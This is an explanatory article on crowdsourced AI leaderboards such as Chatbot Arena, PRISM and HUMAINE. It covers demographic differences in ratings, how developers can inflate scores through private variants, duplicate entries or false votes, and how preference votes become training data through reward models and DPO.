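The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities. Ratings of different qualities were so closely correlated that four broad qualities were enough to summarise them. In the main study, 10% of the overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust and safety. An ordinary chat about football or recipes may give people little reason to think one model safer than another.

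The statistical model extends Bradley-Terry to include ties and differences between groups. It starts with model A's advantage over model B for a particular participant:

η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustment for A − adjustment for B) / √3

Each model's adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one each for the participant's age group, ethnic group and politics. The chances of the three verdicts are then:

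- A wins: e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)
- tie: ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)
- B wins: e^(−η) / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

ν sets how common ties are. When two models are evenly matched (η = 0), they tie 10% of the time if ν is 0.22 and 65% of the time if ν is 3.7. The calculation also pulls the group adjustments towards zero unless the votes support them, so a few odd votes can't easily rearrange a group's ranking.

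Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. Below it, rankings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

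Some of this movement is noise. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, so each win rate has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate. But the groups were similar in size for all three traits, so noise alone should not make the shifts for age about twice as large as those for the other two. The age difference is probably real, and Prolific's *Product Updates* still list age as the largest source of disagreement after Gemini 3 Pro took the lead. But the difference may partly reflect what people talked about, because a retired person asking about blood pressure and a student asking about football could prefer different models even if they had the same tastes.

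### Reweighting the sample

HUMAINE also adjusts its overall ranking to match the census. This is called post-stratification, and in its simplest form it gives each person's vote a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 90 of 100 participants are under 55 and 10 are older, while 40% of the population is older. Each younger person's vote gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and each older person's a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. If 40% of the younger participants and 80% of the older ones prefer model A to model B, A wins 44% of the raw votes but 56% of the weighted ones.

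The winner now depends on the ten older participants. If two of the eight who chose A had chosen B, A would lose with a weighted share of 48%. Large weights always reduce precision in this way. By the standard formula, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the weighted sample of 100 is only about as precise as an unweighted sample of 100²/200 = 50.

HUMAINE applies the census shares to each model's group adjustments instead of to individual votes, so estimates for small groups can draw on data from larger ones. For example, the British data include only 26 observations from Black supporters of the party Reform UK. The statistical model estimates their preferences by adding the effects of being Black and of supporting Reform, so it misses anything particular to the combination. Petrova and colleagues tested this additive assumption using tie rates, and found that combinations of traits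 explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups, depending on the country and the pair of traits. This is indirect evidence of a possible problem, because tie rates measure how often people pick a winner but not which model they pick.

Reweighting a sample can't make up for groups that are absent from it. Everyone over 55 in HUMAINE had signed up to do paid tasks online, so giving them more weight assumes that older people who would never do this have the same preferences. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* explains that the pool now includes expatriate communities from China, the Middle East and other regions, but a Chinese graduate in London may have different preferences from a farmer in Sichuan. Arena can't reweight its public votes by age without knowing the voters' ages.

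### PRISM and the choice of judges

The older PRISM dataset also links each rating to a profile of the rater. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report recruiting its 1,500 participants in late 2023. They roughly matched the American and British samples to the census and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. All participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

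The researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations on any subject, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, with instructions to stay within 50 words so that length would affect the scores less. The participant scored each answer, then continued with the model they had rated highest.

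People with different backgrounds brought up somewhat different subjects. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender. Preferences also differed when people asked the same question. Fourteen people, seven religious and seven not, asked models whether God exists, and they disagreed about which answers were good.

Rankings also depended on who was sampled. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so part of these regional differences may be due to chance.

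Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a small group from the American sample, picked the model that group rated highest, and looked at how the rest of the sample rated it. Larger groups usually made better choices. Choices by men alone tended to be worse for everyone else. When 100 white participants chose instead of a representative 100, the average rating across the whole population was slightly higher, but the rating among non-white people was lower.

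No model won a majority in PRISM. When American participants saw the most popular model beside three others drawn at random, they chose it at most 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. But 45% is a strong result among four options. If the other three were as good as each other, the favourite would beat each of them in about 71% of two-way votes under the Bradley-Terry formula. The same preferences could therefore look like a clear win on Arena, where people vote between two models.

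### When the models' answers are too alike

Even a perfectly representative group of voters can choose only between the answers it sees. For example, some people who write that they are struggling with a loss may want comfort that draws on their faith, while others may want secular advice. If both models give secular advice, the votes can't show that someone wanted faith-based comfort.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how common this is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in their own language and chose among four answers. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

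The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One goes from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other goes from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression, which emphasises individual autonomy. Each answer a person chose was scored 0 at one end of a scale, 0.5 if balanced and 1 at the other end, and the person's score on that scale is the average. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts, and an LLM judge placed those answers on the same scales.

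In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced answers but spread in every direction. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner for secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both scales.

The comparison probably overstates how varied people are. A person's position on a scale comes from only about seven choices, so even people with identical values would get somewhat different scores, while each model's position comes from about three times as many prompts. But this can't explain why the models lean to one side. When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time and survival values 30% of the time.

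Models can write such answers if asked. When the researchers told a model to produce four answers at once that represented diverse values, coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences that Meta released:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
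| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for measuring disagreement. Fradkin and colleagues point out that each Arena prompt gets only one vote. If two Arena voters prefer different models, they may have different tastes or may have asked different things. When ten people judge the same four answers, any disagreement must come from differences between the people.

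### One ranking, several, or one's own

One response to these differences is to keep a single ranking for everybody. It uses all the votes, so its scores are the most precise, and a developer can't pick whichever ranking places its model highest. Many decisions also require one choice for a whole group, as when a school buys one assistant for all its pupils.

The average user may lose fairly little from a single ranking. Fradkin and colleagues used preferences estimated from Arena votes to simulate users choosing among ten models. For 53% of these users, the best model differed from the average user's. Yet giving each user their own best model won only 55% of comparisons against giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro. The win rate reached 65% only when the system used both the user's tastes and the prompt to choose among ten finished answers. Even these gains may be overestimates, because the method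 can count a person's changing wishes as lasting tastes. Although the average gain is small, the common choice can still be a bad one for some people.

Separate rankings for different tasks can show strengths that an overall ranking hides. In the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues sorted, none of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20 by win rate, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. The overall ranking would be a poor guide for someone who needs help with spreadsheets or algebra.

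Separate rankings each rest on fewer votes, and someone has to decide which groups get one. Jung and colleagues divided the prompts into 53 mid-sized categories, which leaves an average of about 97 votes per model in each and a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. They smoothed the win rates to allow for small samples, but didn't adjust them for the strength of each model's opponents. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compares rankings from different demographic groups, but presents the differences it found as hypotheses to test because they may partly reflect small samples.

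A third option is to leave that decision to the reader. Jung and colleagues built a website where users choose categories of prompts, give some of them more weight and see how the ranking changes. The same votes can then give each user a ranking that suits their work. Suppose model X wins 60% of its coding battles and 45% of its writing battles, while model Y wins 50% and 58%. For someone whose work is 70% coding and 30% writing, X scores 55.5% and Y 52.4%. If those proportions are reversed, X scores 49.5% and Y 55.6%.

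Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried the site in 45-minute sessions. One, who was choosing a model for mathematics teaching, removed topics too advanced for the students. Another dismissed a model's 100% win rate because it came from too few votes. A less careful user could trust that win rate, or adjust the weights until their favourite model came first.

Giving some prompts more weight also doesn't make the votes on them more reliable. On mathematics prompts where one answer was right and the other wrong, Arena's voters chose the right one only 74% of the time, according to the language models that checked the answers. A hospital that gives extra weight to medical prompts still gets the opinions of whoever asked Arena medical questions, and there is no way to tell how many of them were doctors.

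## How model providers and voters can shift a public ranking

The companies that Arena ranks choose which models to enter. A company that tests ten versions of a model in private and releases the one with the highest score can move up the ranking even if all ten are equally good. Arena's rules allow this, and it requires no false votes.

### The best of ten identical models

A model's measured score is its true score plus a small error that depends on which voters took part and which prompts they used. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low. But if a developer enters ten identical variants and keeps only the highest score, that score will be too high unless all ten errors are negative, which happens about one time in a thousand (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024).

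The size of the excess depends on the standard error σ and the number of variants N:

expected score of the best variant = true score + σ × c(N)

Here c(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten identical variants should score about 15 points too high. That is as large as the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in early September 2026.

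A standard error is about half the margin that Arena shows beside a score, and it shrinks as the model gets more votes. The table gives the expected excess in points for closely matched models.

| Identical variants | About 1,200 votes each (standard error 10) | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 | 8 |

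Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Going from 10 to 50 variants takes five times as many votes but adds at most 7 points.

The excess also fades after release, because the lucky error in the test votes doesn't carry over to new votes. Suppose the winning variant is 15 points too high after 1,200 test votes. If the platform adds new votes to the old ones, the excess falls to about 8 points after 1,200 new votes and to 1.5 points after 10,800. If the platform discards the test votes, the excess disappears at once.

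Real variants are rarely identical, since they usually come from different rounds of fine-tuning. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is again 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²) = 22.4 points, and the best should score about 34 points above the average variant. On average, 20²/(20² + 10²) = 80% of that lead is real, so with fresh votes it would shrink by about 7 points, to 27.

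The released model really does win more votes, so those 27 points are not a measurement error. But it beat the other variants because it suited the voters' tastes. If all ten variants are equally poor at housing law, the developer may have picked the one that writes the friendliest letters to landlords.

### Who tested models in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how Chatbot Arena treated different companies. They combined records of about two million battles with the leaderboard's history, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and recorded how models answered questions about their identity. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and the study began after they noticed that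 one of these seemed to appear in too few battles.

Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased variants from Meta in March 2025, the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that process images. The small company Reka had one variant, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers called this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large providers.

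LMArena disputed both parts of that description in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It had published its policy on testing unreleased models on 1 March 2024, so the testing itself was not secret, and it said that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

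It is less clear whether the large companies had better access. By LMArena's count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of Cohere's models were presumably part of the researchers' own experiment. The battle records show who tested models but not who asked to, so smaller developers may have been free to test variants but not known that they could.

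LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Willison (2025) found this answer disappointing because a company that can hide its other scores can still pick the highest. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model listing how many variants its developer had tested and all their scores.

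### How many points selection is worth

Singh and colleagues tried the method themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the platform that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena correctly replied that the identical copies' scores did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. The margins were about 21 points either way, and two identical models with such margins would differ by 12 points on average, so chance could easily explain a gap of 17. But this doesn't refute the researchers' argument that a developer can benefit from such chance differences. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part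 of it is probably real.

The two sides disagreed much more about how much a provider could gain from many variants. The newest version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures from its simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The figures can't both be right, because the gain from 20 variants must be larger than the gain from 10. Even the lower figure requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while the standard error at 3,000 votes is only about 6. Most of the simulated gain would therefore have to come from real differences between variants.

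LMArena made the same distinction in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objecting that the simulation mixed luck with real differences. It also argued that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena ran its own simulation of identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and found an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, compared with 14 from the formula above.

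The evidence therefore favours LMArena on how much luck can raise a score, but not on whether that matters. Adding 11 points to the tenth model on the September 2026 list would have moved it to fourth. At the time of the dispute, LMArena also listed tested models after only 2,000 votes, including those cast during testing. At that threshold, the best of 27 identical variants would have launched with a score about 16 points too high.

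*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) has since reported larger gains, of 32 to 56 points for 27 variants, depending on the evaluation settings. These figures come from resampling 4,676 battles, so they include much more noise than a normal launch score. The same paper reports a median of 3,464 votes per model at launch, for which the formula gives 12 points.

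### Uneven sampling and silent retirement

A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. Singh and colleagues found that the highest daily rate for any single model was 34% at both Google and OpenAI, 22% at xAI, 17.9% at Meta and 3.3% at Reka. These are peaks, so the usual differences may have been smaller. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to make the site better for users, and that large companies often have several of them.

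Because the platform reweights votes, appearing in more battles doesn't directly raise a model's score, but it gives the developer more data it could use for training.

The first version of the paper was clearly wrong about the share of open models. According to LMArena, it gave 8.8% because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and the true figure was 40.9%. The current version counts open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, whose developers publish more than the trained parameters. Together the two groups have 38.6% of the data, close to LMArena's figure.

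The platform also has to retire old models, or new ones would get too few votes. Its policy at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models, or if several providers offered a better model at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. They call all 205 "silently retired" because the providers received no notice. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones. With about 120 models in each group, the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

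Retiring models from a public ranking can distort scores if the prompts people submit change afterwards. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A multilingual model retired early in that period would keep a score based mostly on English prompts, even though it might have scored higher later.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. The battles were mostly of the first kind at the start, then shifted to the second. Retiring D halfway through produced a different final ranking of the four models than keeping it. Because the researchers chose the win rates themselves, the simulation shows that the problem is possible but doesn't measure how large it was on Chatbot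 Arena.

Retirement could also split the models into two groups with no battles between them. The Bradley-Terry model could then rank the models within each group, but the votes would provide no basis for comparing the groups.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for its Llama 4 Maverick model. Meta had earned the score with an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. That version entered the leaderboard in second place, and the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)* lists GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash among the models it beat. The downloadable Maverick was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

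A fall of 30 places is far too large to be due to chance. More votes on the experimental version would only have confirmed that people liked it. Style explained part of its success, since its rank fell under the correction for tone and emoji that the platform's researchers introduced that month. LMArena said Meta should have been more open about what it had submitted.

This case is a separate problem from the testing of 27 private variants, although the two became linked. Meta could have misled readers in the same way after testing a single customised model. Nobody outside the two companies knows how the other variants scored, so it is unclear how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

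### What Arena requires now

Arena still lets developers test several variants before release. Under its current policy, each gets its own anonymous label and stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then shares the results privately with the developer and removes the variant.

If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. An earlier rule, in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, applied such a mark only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and LMArena planned to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't define "enough" or specify whether the test votes remain in the final score. If they do, any inflation from lucky test results fades only gradually.

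A company can also put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its general release, if visitors can already chat with it on Arena. For this, it must:

- announce publicly that general access will follow within two weeks
- confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release
- keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days

If the released model turns out to differ from the one Arena tested, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the released version. This rule addresses what happened with Maverick, but it works only if someone notices the difference. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model, but they mostly have to trust the company's statement about a proprietary one.

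Arena has also changed its rules on system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Its April 2026 policy let a provider choose the system prompt for its public model, so a company could have adjusted the tone of the answers without retraining the model. Arena has since removed the sentence that allowed this choice. It also now keeps a public list of retired models.

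Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on variants, for example three at a time for each provider, and permanent publication of every score. The current policy has neither, so readers still can't tell whether a leading model was its developer's only attempt or the best of thirty.

### Entering the same model twice

Banning private testing wouldn't remove the advantage of extra entries. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where a company publicly enters copies of one model under different names. Each copy gets its own votes, so the copies' scores differ by chance, and the company benefits if any of them comes first.

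Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. The copy also becomes a new opponent for every other model, which can help or hurt the company. They proved that this second effect becomes small as the number of votes per pair grows. In simulations based on Arena data, some models gained several places from one or a few copies. This mattered because the leaders were close, and the top model had a win rate of only 58% against the twentieth.

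One proposed remedy requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict the company's order, the models concerned all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1069 and the second 1052, both keep their scores. If the scores are reversed, both get 1052. In either case, the company's best result is the first copy's score, so it gains nothing by entering the second.

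If a company wrongly puts its weaker model first, the method lowers the stronger model's score to the weaker one's. Hays and colleagues found in further simulations that the method still made the overall ranking more accurate when companies made some of these mistakes. But a company often enters several variants because it doesn't know which is best, and it might then do better to enter only one.

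### False votes

People can also shift a ranking by voting dishonestly, whether they work for a developer, support one or have bet on the result. The number of false votes they need depends mainly on how many honest votes the model already has. A model that wins half of its 24,000 votes would need about 1,100 extra wins to gain 15 points, while one with 3,000 votes would need about 135.

Published estimates for Chatbot Arena are of similar magnitude. In 2025 Min and colleagues estimated that hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank, while Huang, Nasr and colleagues put the number at about a thousand. Both groups used recorded or simulated votes rather than the live site, so they measured how sensitive the ranking is to manipulation, not how often it happens.

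Random pairing makes it harder for voters to target a particular model. If a site draws evenly from 100 models, each one appears in 2% of battles, so someone would have to go through about 55,000 battles to cast 1,100 votes on it. Hiding the models' names is a weaker barrier, because voters can recognize a model by its style.

Accounts also help, because they let a platform limit each person's votes and examine a voter's whole record. Angelopoulos said in Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026), a podcast interview, that about half of the site's users were logged in. Requiring everyone to log in would extend these checks to all voters, but it would also turn away honest visitors who came to ask one question. Arena's check for anomalous voting, which works only on heavy users, would probably miss false votes spread across hundreds of people.

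New models' scores are the easiest to manipulate because they are based on few votes, and new models also get the most attention. Waiting for more votes before publishing a score protects against both false votes and random error, but it delays the results that developers and the press want most.

### Arena's customers

Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. The service, which started on 16 September 2025, gives AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's users. According to the research firm Sacra, customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. Arena therefore earns more when a developer tests more, and the developer gains more from picking its best variant when it has tested many.

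The business's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from 30 million dollars in December 2025 to 100 million by late June 2026. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that this income does not recur the way subscription income does, so it could fall quickly if labs tested less.

Investors have put $450 million into LMArena over three rounds. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the first round of $100 million in May 2025 (TechIntelPro, *LMArena Raises $100M for AI Evaluation Platform*, 2025). The company raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Cooley. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the third round of $200 million in October 2026.

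In a podcast, TechCrunch (2026) asked the founders how they could build a neutral benchmark when the companies they rank are also their backers. Some of the lead investors own shares in AI labs, though none is a lab itself. Lightspeed, for example, has invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures in OpenAI.

Arena's Angelopoulos described the public leaderboard to Latent Space as a charity and said that providers can't pay to put models on it or take them off. In *AI Evaluations*, the announcement of its paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate all public models by the same method regardless of commercial interests. It also promised flexible prices for open-weight models and nonprofit institutions, which should help organizations other than the largest labs afford testing.

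None of the evidence in the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that Arena altered a score for a customer. Doing so would also put Arena's business at risk, because companies pay for its data and cite its rankings only as long as people trust them. Outsiders can partly check for altered scores by running the published code on the votes that Arena releases.

A lab that pays for a detailed analysis of what voters liked and disliked can adjust its next model to suit them and earn a higher score, even if the leaderboard counts every vote accurately. Nobody can detect this advantage from the public code, and the leaderboard doesn't show which companies are customers or how much testing they bought. Competition puts little pressure on its operator to disclose more, since Yupp, which The Next Web describes as the only other startup with a crowdsourced ranking of this kind, closed in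 March 2026.

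## How public judgements become training data

Votes can improve a model as well as rank it. If a developer knows what people asked, what two models answered and which answer won, it can train its next model to write answers more like the winning ones.

### What one battle contains

When the tenant asks for a letter about the broken boiler, Arena records the request, the two letters and the vote. The request is useful even without the vote, because it shows what people want from an assistant. A developer who sees many requests for letters can add more letter-writing to its training data, or have another model write good answers to similar requests. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can do this without training on the Arena conversations themselves.

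Old prompts also help a developer prepare for new ones because many are repeated. Singh and colleagues analysed 197,217 single-exchange conversations that Chatbot Arena sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the collection by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word.

Developers can fine-tune a model to imitate the winning letter. The model learns to predict the letter piece by piece, just as it learned to predict web text. But the letter only had to beat one rival, so it may still contain errors. If it cites a statute that does not exist, the model learns to write that too. Many battles also have no winner to imitate. In the Arena battles that Fradkin and colleagues studied, 17% of votes were ties and 15% were "both are bad".

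The two letters together with the vote are preference data, which tell the model what to avoid as well as what to copy.

### From votes to a reward model

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. For each pair, training tries to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the function that style control uses to turn a number into a probability. If the reward model scores both letters equally, it predicts a 50% chance that the tenant picks the winner, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the winner 2 points higher, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the winner 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

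This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a strength of e^r for each answer. Minimising the loss means finding the scores that make the actual votes most probable, which is how Arena calculates its ranking. A leaderboard needs only one strength per model, but a reward model has to estimate the strength of a new answer from the text alone. As on the leaderboard, only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to the scores of all answers to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the rewards for other answers to that prompt.

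The developer then has the language model write several answers to each prompt, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to the ones people voted on.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs directly:

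loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. The number β, often around 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the original, with smaller values allowing larger changes. The formula is the reward-model loss with β × log(π/π₀) as the reward.

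### The public collections

Several organisations have published conversations or votes that anyone can use for training, subject to a licence.

| Collection | Origin | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Conversations (2023) | Volunteers who wrote and ranked the messages | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) | Visitors to Chatbot Arena and the Vicuna demonstration site | One million conversations with 25 models, without votes | LMSYS's own, which allows commercial use but not redistribution |
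| Arena's 100,000-vote release | Battles from June to August 2024 | About 100,000 votes | Creative Commons for prompts; model companies' terms for answers |
| Arena's 140,000-vote release | Battles from April to July 2025 | About 140,000 votes | As above |
| Compar:IA (July 2026 release) | Visitors to the French government's platform | 641,277 conversation turns and about 208,000 reactions | French Open Licence 2.0 and Creative Commons |

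OpenAssistant is unusual because people wrote the assistant's replies as well as the questions. More than 13,500 volunteers took part, and they also ranked alternative replies to the same message. In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on fewer than 10,000 examples from OpenAssistant's top-ranked replies. The resulting model, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score when GPT-4 graded their answers to a small set of questions. This is weak evidence that Guanaco matched ChatGPT, but the work showed that a small, well-chosen set of human examples could produce a usable assistant. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, note that most of OpenAssistant is in English or Spanish.

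LMSYS-Chat-1M has been useful mainly for its prompts. According to Google's report on its open-weight Gemma 2 models, the company used the prompts in training but not the answers. This avoids copying the mistakes of the 2023 models that wrote those answers.

Arena's two vote releases have mostly helped researchers build models of the voters. Fradkin and colleagues, for example, used both releases to estimate what different people value in an answer. The licences also favour this approach, since many companies' terms forbid using their models' output to train competing models.

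Compar:IA's licence is simpler and its prompts are mostly French, which makes it useful for developers who lack French preference data. Zilinskas and colleagues used it to study voting, not to train an assistant. Only about two-thirds of the reactions produced a French pair with a winner.

### Who receives Arena's data

Companies with models on Arena can get data without waiting for a public release. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a share of the model's battles. According to Singh and colleagues, Arena's policy in early 2025 let developers request up to 20% of the battles involving their models, including the votes.

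"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated how much Chatbot Arena data each provider received by counting its models' battles. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, about 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit laboratories such as Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI.

These shares understate how many prompts a large company sees, because each prompt goes to two models. If OpenAI's models filled 20.4% of all places in battles and were never paired with each other, the company would have seen about 41% of the prompts. A company also sees more prompts if it enters several models. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three.

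LMArena disputed the paper's original figure for open models and defended its practice of showing the best models more often. That practice helps explain why the shares were unequal. The estimates cover only the data that providers received, and outsiders rarely know how much of it a company used for training.

### What Arena data did for one model

To test how useful such data could be, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, each time on about 166,000 examples. The share of examples from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

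The three models then answered Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. The researchers also tested the three models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Arena share of the training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
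| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and nearly three-quarters of the gain came with the first 30%. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the Arena data didn't make the model better at exam questions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena, but one exam is a narrow basis for a claim about all other tasks, since an improvement in writing letters, for example, would not show up on MMLU.

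LMArena objected to Singh and colleagues' claim of a 112% performance gain, which is the relative rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard is a static benchmark that uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was calculated across different models and may not hold for a model trained heavily on Arena's own prompts.

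GPT-4o, the judge, could also have inflated the gain. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people do. GPT-4o wasn't judging its own answers here, but if many of the Arena examples contained answers from OpenAI's models, the fine-tuned models may have learned a style that GPT-4o rates highly. The size of the gain is therefore doubtful, though training on Arena prompts plausibly helps models answer other Arena prompts.

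### Five million votes on images

Arena has since trained models on its own votes and tested the results with real voters. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Arena, used two open-weight text-to-image models, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. They trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from April 2025 to June 2026, after filtering out careless voters and poor prompts.

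When FLUX.2-dev was trained on this reward alone, the reward kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. They became generically decorative and sometimes left out things the user had asked for. A vote shows which image someone prefers overall, so it contains little information about whether every requested object is there.

The researchers therefore added checklists. A language model turned 10,000 prompts into yes-or-no questions, about 18 for each prompt, and another model checked the images against them. A second checklist lowered the reward for unrequested additions, but only if the user wanted the prompt followed strictly. Penalising additions to every image also removed harmless background detail.

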